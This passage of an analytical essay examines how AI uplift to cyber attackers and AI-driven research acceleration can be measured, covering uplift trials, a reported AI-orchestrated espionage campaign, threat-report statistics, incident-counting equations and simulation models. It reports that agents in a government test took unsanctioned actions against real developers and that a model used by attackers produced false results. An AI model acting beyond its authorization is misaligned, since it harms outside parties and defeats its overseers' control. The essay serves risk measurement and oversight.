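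People who almost never succeed without the agent have a lot to gain from it, so this is good evidence of large potential uplift on these challenges. But it is not a second trial, because the researchers ran the agent themselves, and a novice might struggle to install it or fail to notice when it had stopped working. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the agent had a newer model and could act by itself.

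Attackers may not use AI even when it would reliably help them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025) argues that how often people misuse a model depends on its ease of use and on attackers' beliefs, as well as on its benchmark performance. A scammer who thinks that flawless AI-written emails are less likely to be marked as spam may adopt AI whether or not this is true. The paper described observed adoption by attackers as low, but that judgement soon needed revising.

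### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. After a ten-day investigation, it concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, perhaps four to six times per target, while AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The model's output included false results, such as supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check it.

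This case is close to conclusive evidence of plausibility. It also provides some evidence about performance, since a handful of successes in about 30 attempts is a low rate, but nobody knows how the same group would have done without AI.

The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did, which is as poor a guide to uplift as the share of code that AI writes. If the group could have attacked only ten of the 30 targets without AI, then AI tripled its attempts. If it would otherwise have assigned enough people to attack all 30, AI mainly reduced its costs. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced, which makes the second possibility realistic. The group's resources also make the case weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now run such campaigns.

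Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. Anthropic itself detected the campaign, identified the attackers and confirmed the successful break-ins, and it described the victims only by sector. It could see how the attackers used Claude but not whether they also used other models. Its report first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was far too high, and Anthropic holds the logs needed to check it.

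### What threat reports count

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the person behind it, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

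The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If the mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would need to have become about 2.5 times as good at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others, to produce this result. That is a large improvement for one year, but conceivable for a company that was expanding its detection after the espionage campaign.

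The 832 accounts were also chosen from a larger number of banned accounts because Anthropic had enough detail to classify what their users did. Someone who asks for help with every stage of an attack leaves more detail than someone who asks one ambiguous question. The data are stronger evidence of what the known attackers did. Two-thirds of them used AI to write malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered.

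Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It defines uplift as the harm caused with AI beyond what would have occurred without it. This is the right comparison, but the case studies have no control group and rely on investigators' judgement of an attack's speed, scale and depth. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it stresses "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common any method is.

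Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards may have prevented misuse, the attackers may have had no access to Mythos, or Anthropic may have missed it. In one reported case, criminals spent three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so misuse can be hidden even in a legitimate customer's account.

### From news story to database entry

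Who finds a case, and who decides that AI was involved, depends on the type of record.

| Record | Who detects the case | Who decides that AI was involved | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's threat report | The company's software and investigators | The company, from its own logs | Misuse of other companies' models, and cases it keeps private |
| Report by a victim or security firm | Staff who notice the attack | Investigators, from traces the attacker left | Unnoticed attacks, and attacks where AI left no trace |
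| Public incident database | Mostly journalists and their sources | The news story, then whoever classifies it | Anything the press does not cover |

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Several of its entries are not incidents in the ordinary sense. For example, the OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) covers Anthropic's analysis of the 832 accounts. Someone counting entries would count the 832 accounts as one incident, and might count the espionage campaign twice if it also has its own entry.

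Other entries attribute broad trends to AI. OECD's *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cyberattacks in South Korea* (2026) reports a 19.5% rise in cyber incidents in half a year, but that figure covers all incidents, not just those involving AI. OECD's *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026) reports that ransomware attacks doubled in a year. It links AI to the risk that employees expose confidential data by using it, which is unrelated to attackers' abilities. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports a claim by cybersecurity researchers that hackers more than doubled their attacks by using AI. Supporting that claim would require a record of the same hackers' earlier attacks.

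Security companies' figures are similarly vague about AI's role. The Economist's *From ChatGPT to deepfakes* quotes an estimate by the technology company IBM that AI was involved in one in six data breaches in a year. "Involved" could mean that AI planned the attack or that it corrected the spelling in one email.

Criminals' conversations provide evidence that does not depend on AI companies or victims. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses underground forum posts collected by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre to study how interested criminals are in AI tools and whether the tools help people learn to commit cybercrime. Forum posts can reveal failed experiments, which rarely appear in incident records, but not how many attacks follow, and the most careful criminals probably don't discuss their methods on forums.

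### Agents that acted without authorization

Some of the AI cyber incidents of 2026 had no human attacker. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

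Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so these cases are evidence about how well people can control AI, not about how much AI helps criminals. A database that lists both under "AI cyber attack" will overstate human misuse. AISI knows how many runs it carried out, so it can calculate that about 8% went wrong with open internet access and some safety filters off. No such rate can be calculated for human misuse, because nobody knows how many people tried it.

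### How records can double while attempts stay flat

The number of recorded cases of human misuse depends on four quantities:

recorded incidents = attempts × chance of detection × chance of attribution to AI × chance of reporting

Attempts are attacks in which people use AI. Each chance applies to the cases that remain after the previous step, so the chance of reporting is the share of detected, correctly attributed attacks that somebody makes public. The equation leaves out duplicates and attacks wrongly blamed on AI, both of which would add to the total. In this invented example, the number of attempts is the same in both years:

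| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of attribution to AI | 25% | 32% |
| Chance of reporting | 40% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

Each of the three chances rises by less than a third, but the increases together double the number of records (1.25 × 1.28 × 1.25 = 2). The chances could easily rise at the same time, because after a famous case AI companies improve their monitoring, investigators look harder for signs of AI, and journalists become more interested in what they find.

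Recorded incidents can also fall while misuse grows. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer cannot monitor its use. If half of an AI company's malicious users switched to such a model, the company would record about half as many incidents, even if those users then attacked more often.

### Bounds on the number of attempts

We multiply the three chances to get the recording rate, which is the share of attempts that end up in the records. We then divide the number of records by this rate to get the number of attempts. If we know only a range for each chance, we get a range for the number of attempts, which is another case of partial identification.

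Suppose there are 40 records, and experts put the chance of detection between 10% and 40%, attribution between 20% and 60%, and reporting between 30% and 80%. The recording rate is then at least 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% and at most 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 19.2%. Dividing the 40 records by these rates gives between about 210 and 6,700 attempts. Chance variation widens the range slightly. Collecting the records more carefully would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the recording rate.

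A change in attempts can be easier to estimate than the total:

growth in attempts = growth in records / growth in recording rate

If records double and the recording rate rises by half, attempts have grown by a third, whatever the initial recording rate. If records double and the change in the recording rate could be anywhere from none to a tripling, attempts could have fallen by a third or doubled. To show that attempts rose at all, an analyst needs to establish that the recording rate less than doubled. Assuming a separate range for each year is not enough, because with the range of 0.6% to 19.2% in both years, attempts could have fallen to a sixteenth or risen 64-fold.

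Better information about detection would narrow these bounds. Goldstein and Sastry note that no third party verifies whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Independent testers could check by opening accounts, imitating known attackers in a harmless setting, and counting how many of them the company detects. Repeating the test each year would show whether detection had improved, although real attackers may be better at hiding than testers.

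Comparing two lists of cases can also help estimate the total number, including cases on neither list. Suppose an AI company finds 60 campaigns that used its model, a security firm finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The company found 12 of the firm's 40 campaigns, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all campaigns, there were 60 / 0.3 = 200 in total. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. In practice it probably does, because careless attackers are easier for everyone to catch and companies share what they find. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate of 200 too low.

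### Before and after a release

Another approach is to test whether attacks rose when a model came out, without identifying which attacks involved AI. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) does this for the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using reports of malicious internet addresses. It estimates an immediate jump of 1.12 million reports a week and no significant change in the trend afterwards. In terms of the trend equation for AI progress, the jump d is large and the acceleration g is indistinguishable from zero.

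The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group without ChatGPT, since much of the world could use it at once. Anything else that changed that winter, including how people report malicious addresses, could have caused the jump. The pattern is also odd for an effect of AI. People need time to hear about a new tool and learn to misuse it, so one would expect attacks to climb over months instead of jumping immediately and then levelling off.

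Defenders also gain access to new models. In a two-week exercise, AISI used advanced models to look for faults in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 5% succeed, causing 50 break-ins. A new model would double their success rate to 10% against unchanged defences, but defenders use the same model to fix enough weaknesses to keep it at 5%. A before-and-after comparison would find 50 break-ins in both years. This correctly measures the net effect of releasing the model, but it does not measure the uplift the model gives attackers. If defenders also used the model to detect more attacks, recorded incidents would rise even though break-ins had not.

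### Bans and staggered access

Researchers can form a comparison group when some people can't use a model or get it later than others. When Italy banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, they could compare Italian programmers with those in other European countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians with older GitHub accounts became slightly less likely to release software, while those with newer accounts showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that, without ChatGPT, experienced Italians became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

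These studies measure software development, not attacks. Their method could be applied to attackers if bans worked, but often they don't. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers and found that its use was at first no lower in countries without legal access, and later substantially higher. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes research that tracked new users of Tor, a network that hides a person's location, because people may use it to get around a ban.

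This leakage can hide most of an effect. Suppose that using AI makes a hacker attack 50% more often, and that 40% of hackers use it where it is legal and 30% where it is banned. AI then raises total attacks by 20% in countries where it is legal and 15% in countries where it is banned, so the measured difference between them is only about 4%. If hackers used AI more in the countries with bans, as scientists apparently did, AI would seem to reduce attacks.

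Cyber attacks also cross borders. Incident records usually give the victim's country, but a ban changes what people in the attacker's country can do, and attackers try to hide where they are.

Staggered release offers a different comparison. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, while weaker models remained generally available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If safeguards and monitoring deter attackers from using closed models, attacks that need a given level of capability should rise when an open-weight model reaches that level, several months after a closed one did. Having two dates for the same capability makes a coincidental match less likely than having one. But everyone can download an open-weight model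 at the same time, so there is still no group without access, and the developer can't see how people use it. People can also get around access restrictions, and CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of unauthorized use of Mythos.

A company could learn more by admitting vetted defenders to a restricted model in random order. It could then estimate how much the model helps defenders by comparing break-ins at organisations admitted early with those at organisations still waiting. No company could give attackers access at random, so estimates of their uplift would still have to come from trials with volunteers. But knowing how much defenders had gained would let an analyst begin to separate the model's effect on defence from its effect on attacks, which a before-and-after comparison combines.

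## Simulating losses and feedback that have not been observed

Incident records can't show what losses attacks with stronger AI models would cause, and no record is long enough to show whether AI that speeds up AI research will keep speeding it up. Researchers estimate both with structural models, and the results depend heavily on guessed inputs.

### Nine models of cyber losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats their approach as one of two main methods in a very young field. Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack, ranging from amateurs who send phishing emails to state spies. The models split the number of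 attempts in the expected-harm equation into two factors and give the result in money:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue with 14 kinds of step, such as gaining access to a network or moving between machines. They keep only the steps whose failure would ruin the attack and assume that the attacker must succeed at all of them. The chance for each step is conditional on success at the previous one, so they can multiply the chances together. As a result, a small change at every step has a large effect on the total. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time, but if AI raises each step to 88%, that becomes 28%. An expert who mistakenly puts each step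 at 88% instead of 80% would overestimate the attack's chance of success by the same amount.

The baseline describes losses when attackers get little or no help from AI. Murray and colleagues based it on police and government reports, security companies and the specialist press, mostly covering the previous two or three years. One expert reviewed each model. These sources rarely give the chance of success at each step, because attackers publicise only their successes and victims often keep quiet.

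Experts estimated the effect of AI using tasks from two benchmarks as reference points. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts imagined an AI system that can complete a particular task but nothing harder, and estimated each input for attackers who use it. When a new model comes out, an analyst can look up the estimate that matches its score without asking the experts again. The method stops working once models can do the hardest task, the same ceiling METR's suite reached.

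The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, working on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and revised them, as is done in a Delphi study. With ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to supply up to 50 estimates per round. Human experts could not do this for all nine scenarios, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

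The last step is Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. For quantities such as damage, the average of an expert's distribution is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If damage per attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $2 million, the mean is $475,000. The mean depends heavily on the highest value, which is probably the one the expert knows least about.

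With the best AI models of October 2025, estimated losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and they were higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could do every benchmark task. Losses from phishing by amateurs increased most. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce losses. One reason was that the simulated experts thought current tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other was an artefact of their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the example above, cutting the highest value from $2 million to $350,000 reduces the mean from $475,000 to $200,000 without changing the most likely value.

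### Which input drives the spread

A smaller invented model shows how uncertainty passes from the inputs to the result. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Experts then estimate the inputs for groups that use AI:

| Input | Best guess with AI | 90% range | Share of the spread in losses |
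|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 150 | 75 to 300 | 15% |
| Attempts per group | 12 | 8 to 18 | 5% |
| Chance of success | 15% | 12% to 19% | under 2% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $40,000 to $1 million | 79% |

(The ranges are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the shares refer to the variance of the logarithm of the loss.)

Multiplying the best guesses gives $54 million. If the inputs vary independently, 90% of simulated losses fall between about $9 million and $330 million. Their mean is $99 million, much higher than the median, because a few very bad years raise it.

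A perfect uplift trial would reveal the exact chance of success, but it would lower the top of the range only from about $331 million to $326 million. Learning the exact damage per success would narrow the range to between $23 million and $124 million. In this example, studying insurance claims is therefore a better next step for estimating losses than running another trial.

The ratio of losses with and without AI is easier to estimate. AI doesn't change the damage per success in this invented example, so an error in that figure changes both totals by the same proportion and cancels out. Losses rise 2.7-fold, with a range from 1.2 to 6.2 if the other baseline figures are accurate. Murray and colleagues also report their main results as multiples of the baseline, although in their models AI can change the damage too. They found that all four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty,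 so no single study would help as much as one would in the invented example.

The range also depends on whether errors in the inputs are correlated. An expert who expects many more attackers may also expect them to do more damage. If all four inputs were always high together or low together, the range in the example would run from $3 million to $1 billion. Murray and colleagues account for some of this correlation by drawing all the inputs for each run from the same expert.

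The experts' own ranges probably understate the uncertainty. For the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts roughly agreed on probabilities, differing by 6% or less on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in losses was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Neither group has a track record on this question, so we can't tell which to believe. One human expert gave a value three times below the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

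### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

There is even less data on whether AI research will accelerate itself than on losses from cyber attacks, which have a long history without AI. The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws far-reaching conclusions from this figure in four steps.

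First, capability depends on training compute and on software improvements that make better use of it. If AI speeds up only the software, software must more than double its pace for capability to improve twice as fast. When software provides a share s of normal progress, it has to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as normal, which is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

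Software progress takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labor. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important and combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, so software progress rises with the square root of labor. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times then takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of one third instead of one half, the required increase would be 8 to 27 times, and with two thirds, about 3 to 5 times.

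Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labor uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the uplift may be about tenfold, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower. This is close to the 12-fold average in Anthropic's informal staff polls, which are weak evidence.

In the final step, better AI should make researchers faster still, which should bring the next improvement sooner. What Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

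Running the same chain forwards, from researcher uplift to total progress, gives a smaller speedup. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, based on code output up to mid-2026, was 2.5. Under Cotra's assumptions, that would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast and total progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The difference may arise because uplift has risen since then, or because Kwa's or METR's estimates are wrong. Working backwards from a total to one of its causes also adds the errors from every step to the answer.

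### When feedback sustains itself

Cotra's extrapolation requires the effect of compounding to outweigh diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this in terms of self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI keeps accelerating its own progress without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs.

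Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half as much compute is enough to reach the same capability. Let E be the percentage increase in the rate of improvement when A rises by 1% and outside inputs stay fixed. If E is constant, then:

dA/dt = kA^E

The growth rate of A falls over time when E is below 1, stays constant when E is 1 (exponential growth), and keeps rising when E is above 1. E has two parts. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. This part is usually well below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The other is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms.

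Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to improve threefold a year and now improves twice as fast on a log scale, or ninefold a year. We then freeze staff and compute. The table gives the pace after the freeze as a multiple of the original threefold pace.

| E | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
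| 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 16.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | infinite after 11 months | – |

(An infinite pace means that the equation no longer applies, because something would run out first.)

Every row starts from the same doubled pace, so measuring that pace more precisely would not show which row applies. Freezing the inputs is also unrealistic. While companies keep hiring and buying chips, progress can stay fast even if E is well below 1.

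To estimate the strength of the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product that exceeds 1 whenever E does:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data on compute and capability that the last term is 6.5. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires each additional ECI point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

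The middle term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly the same period Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable benefit to a self-reported fourfold uplift. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives an uplift of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The product of the terms is about 0.56, well below 1.

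At least two uncertainties could change this result. The 9% return is an average over 16 points, and the return has probably been rising. If the first eight points had made engineers only 20% more productive and the last eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be 15%, which is at the threshold. The estimated return to research could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to 7%, and the 9% return would exceed it.

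Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall, because AI may speed up some parts of research but not others, and some improvements have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, to illustrate the common view that agents mostly take the low-hanging fruit. In a METR test that fits this view, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than those of human programmers. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company finds such work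 increasingly valuable.

Acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so even explosive acceleration need not spread to the broad ones.

In a July note on an earlier version of the paper (METR, 2026), two of its co-authors call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration gives some reason to doubt that progress was feeding on itself by mid-2026, but it doesn't exclude the future Cotra describes.

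### Fitting a simulator to data

Murray and colleagues choose their inputs first and then simulate the losses. Simulation-based inference instead starts with observed data and searches for inputs that make a simulator's output resemble it. The aim, according to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), is to find the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each set of parameters given the data.

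Bayes' rule provides this distribution if we can calculate the likelihood, the probability of the data under each set of parameters. For a complicated simulator, nobody can usually write down a formula for the likelihood. *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (2016) describes a common way around the problem, approximate Bayesian computation:

1. Draw parameters at random from the prior, the distribution that expresses what we believed before seeing the data.
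2. Run the simulator with those parameters.
3. Keep the parameters if the output is within a distance ε of the data, and discard them otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough accepted sets to approximate the posterior.

A small ε gives a better approximation but means discarding most of the runs. Newer methods train a neural network on many simulated examples so that it learns which parameters tend to produce which outputs. Given the real data, the network then returns a distribution over parameters.

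Take a very simple simulator in which the yearly gain in ECI is 6.5 × (ln c + ln a), where c is the growth factor of training compute and a is that of algorithmic efficiency. The observed gain is about 15 points a year. The simulator reproduces it whenever c × a is about 10:

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Simulated gain | Gain if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
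| 5-fold | 2-fold | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 15 points | 9 points |

All three rows fit the past equally well, but they imply very different effects from a freeze on compute. A longer record of ECI scores would determine the product of the two factors more precisely but would not separate them. Only a different kind of data can fix this identification failure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that is still true, efficiency has been growing by a factor of only 2 to 2.5 a year, which is some evidence against the tenfold estimate that would put the feedback loop past its threshold. However, public figures for compute have become scarce since 2024.

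Different equations can fit the same past too. Cunningham and colleagues compare two possible relations between capability C, efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The two equations give the same capability while efficiency (A) is smaller than compute (T). If T is 100 and A is 80, both give 8,000. If compute then stays at 100 while AI researchers raise efficiency to 400, capability reaches 40,000 under the first equation but stops at 10,000 under the second. Data from before compute stopped growing could not show which equation is right.

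Other researchers have found evidence that algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones, which supports an equation somewhere between the two. But this pattern may exist because companies expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that exploit it. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need more. The equation could therefore change in response to the event an analyst wants to simulate.

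### Simulation compared with direct estimation

The two approaches tend to fail in different ways:

| | Direct estimation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Low in a well-run trial, often high in observational records | Unknown, because it depends on whether the equations and guesses are right |
| Variance | High when events are rare | Can be as low as the assumed ranges allow |
| Delay | Has to wait for outcomes | Can come before any outcome, though panels of experts take weeks or months |
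| Transparency | Others can recheck the raw data if the owner releases them | Anyone can rerun published code, but the reasons behind an expert's number are hard to check |
| What-if questions | Limited to conditions someone has observed | Covers any condition the equations include |

A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a small trial estimates an effect without bias but with a typical error of ten points, while a simulation is four points too high on average, with random errors of three points. The simulation's overall error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, half that of the trial. With 16 times as many participants, the trial's error would fall to 2.5 points, making it more accurate than the simulation. In practice, an analyst usually knows a simulation's random error but not its bias, so this comparison is possible only after the real effect has been observed.

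The main argument for simulation is that nobody should wait for enough catastrophes to estimate their frequency. If a type of attack hasn't happened in 20 years, and its yearly probability is constant, the data rule out only probabilities above about 14% a year with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without an attack, and AI would change during that time.

Murray and colleagues also point out that current safety frameworks start from capabilities. A company that adds safeguards when a model passes some test never estimates how much they reduce the risk, so it can't show that they are sufficient. A simulation can at least compare two safeguards, for example one that halves the number of attackers with access and one that makes one step of the attack harder. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) mentions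 a precedent in nuclear power, where the US regulator uses expert estimates to assess accident risk.

Critics can reply that the precedent is weaker than it looks. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, and the pump doesn't change its behaviour when they improve the reactor, but attackers do adapt. Murray and colleagues concede that the players in cyber crime constantly react to each other and that their own models will need frequent replacement.

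A more basic complaint is that precise outputs can hide guessed inputs. In the invented model, the figure of $99 million a year comes mostly from a guess about the worst plausible damage, though it sounds like a measurement. Running the model a million times instead of 10,000 would make the figure more precise but no more accurate. People may also quote the figure without its range, or choose inputs that produce the conclusion they want.

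Murray and colleagues answer that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "high" may not notice that they disagree. This is a convincing reason to publish every input, but it doesn't make the total reliable enough to trigger a policy. For now, the models are better suited to identifying the most important unknown and comparing safeguards. If a policy needs a total, results from several sets of equations and several groups of experts would show the uncertainty more accurately than the interval from one of each. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* treats expert estimates as a temporary substitute that uplift studies and better evaluations should gradually replace.

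### Tests against past forecasts and partial data

Even if a simulated event has never happened, analysts can check some of the simulation's predictions against observed data. They can run the simulation on only the data available at an earlier date and compare its output with what happened next. They can also check intermediate results, such as the number of attacks and the success rate implied by a model of ransomware losses. Insurers and security companies could compare these with their own cases, although changes in detection would complicate the comparison, as they do for all incident records. Accurate predictions of common attacks would also be weak evidence that a simulation can predict sabotage of a power grid, which has different inputs and very few past cases.

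Models of compounding research should predict faster discovery outside AI companies' own benchmarks. In an August 2026 note, METR looked for this acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records avoid the problem of the ECI scale, but a burst of discoveries could also come from more people searching.

Forecasts with a date and a number are the easiest to score. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 lies entirely above that range, which should reduce confidence in the assumptions behind the forecast. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the rival models considered such a result. If a model with weak feedback gave a 5% chance of a speed-up this large and a model with strong feedback gave 40%, the result multiplies the odds in favour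 of strong feedback by eight. Someone who had thought weak feedback four times as likely as strong feedback should now think strong feedback twice as likely as weak. The update should be smaller if other causes, such as hiring or a late start on reinforcement learning, could have produced the same speed-up.

Other forecasts are still open. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute, which combines compute and algorithmic efficiency, was to triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. A single outcome can't show whether either number was well judged, because an event with an 8% chance sometimes happens. Modellers therefore need to make many such forecasts, including some about the next few months.

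In the example with frozen inputs, six months would probably be too short to tell whether feedback is self-sustaining. The pace by then would be 1.6 times the old pace if E is 0.8 and 2.6 times if E is 1.2, and METR's current interval includes both. After a year, the figures would be 1.4 and 3.6, a gap that METR's method might detect. If staff and compute were still growing, both figures would be higher, and an analyst would have to subtract the effect of that growth before comparing them. Companies already have the necessary data on staff and compute, and Cunningham and colleagues list which figures companies could publish.
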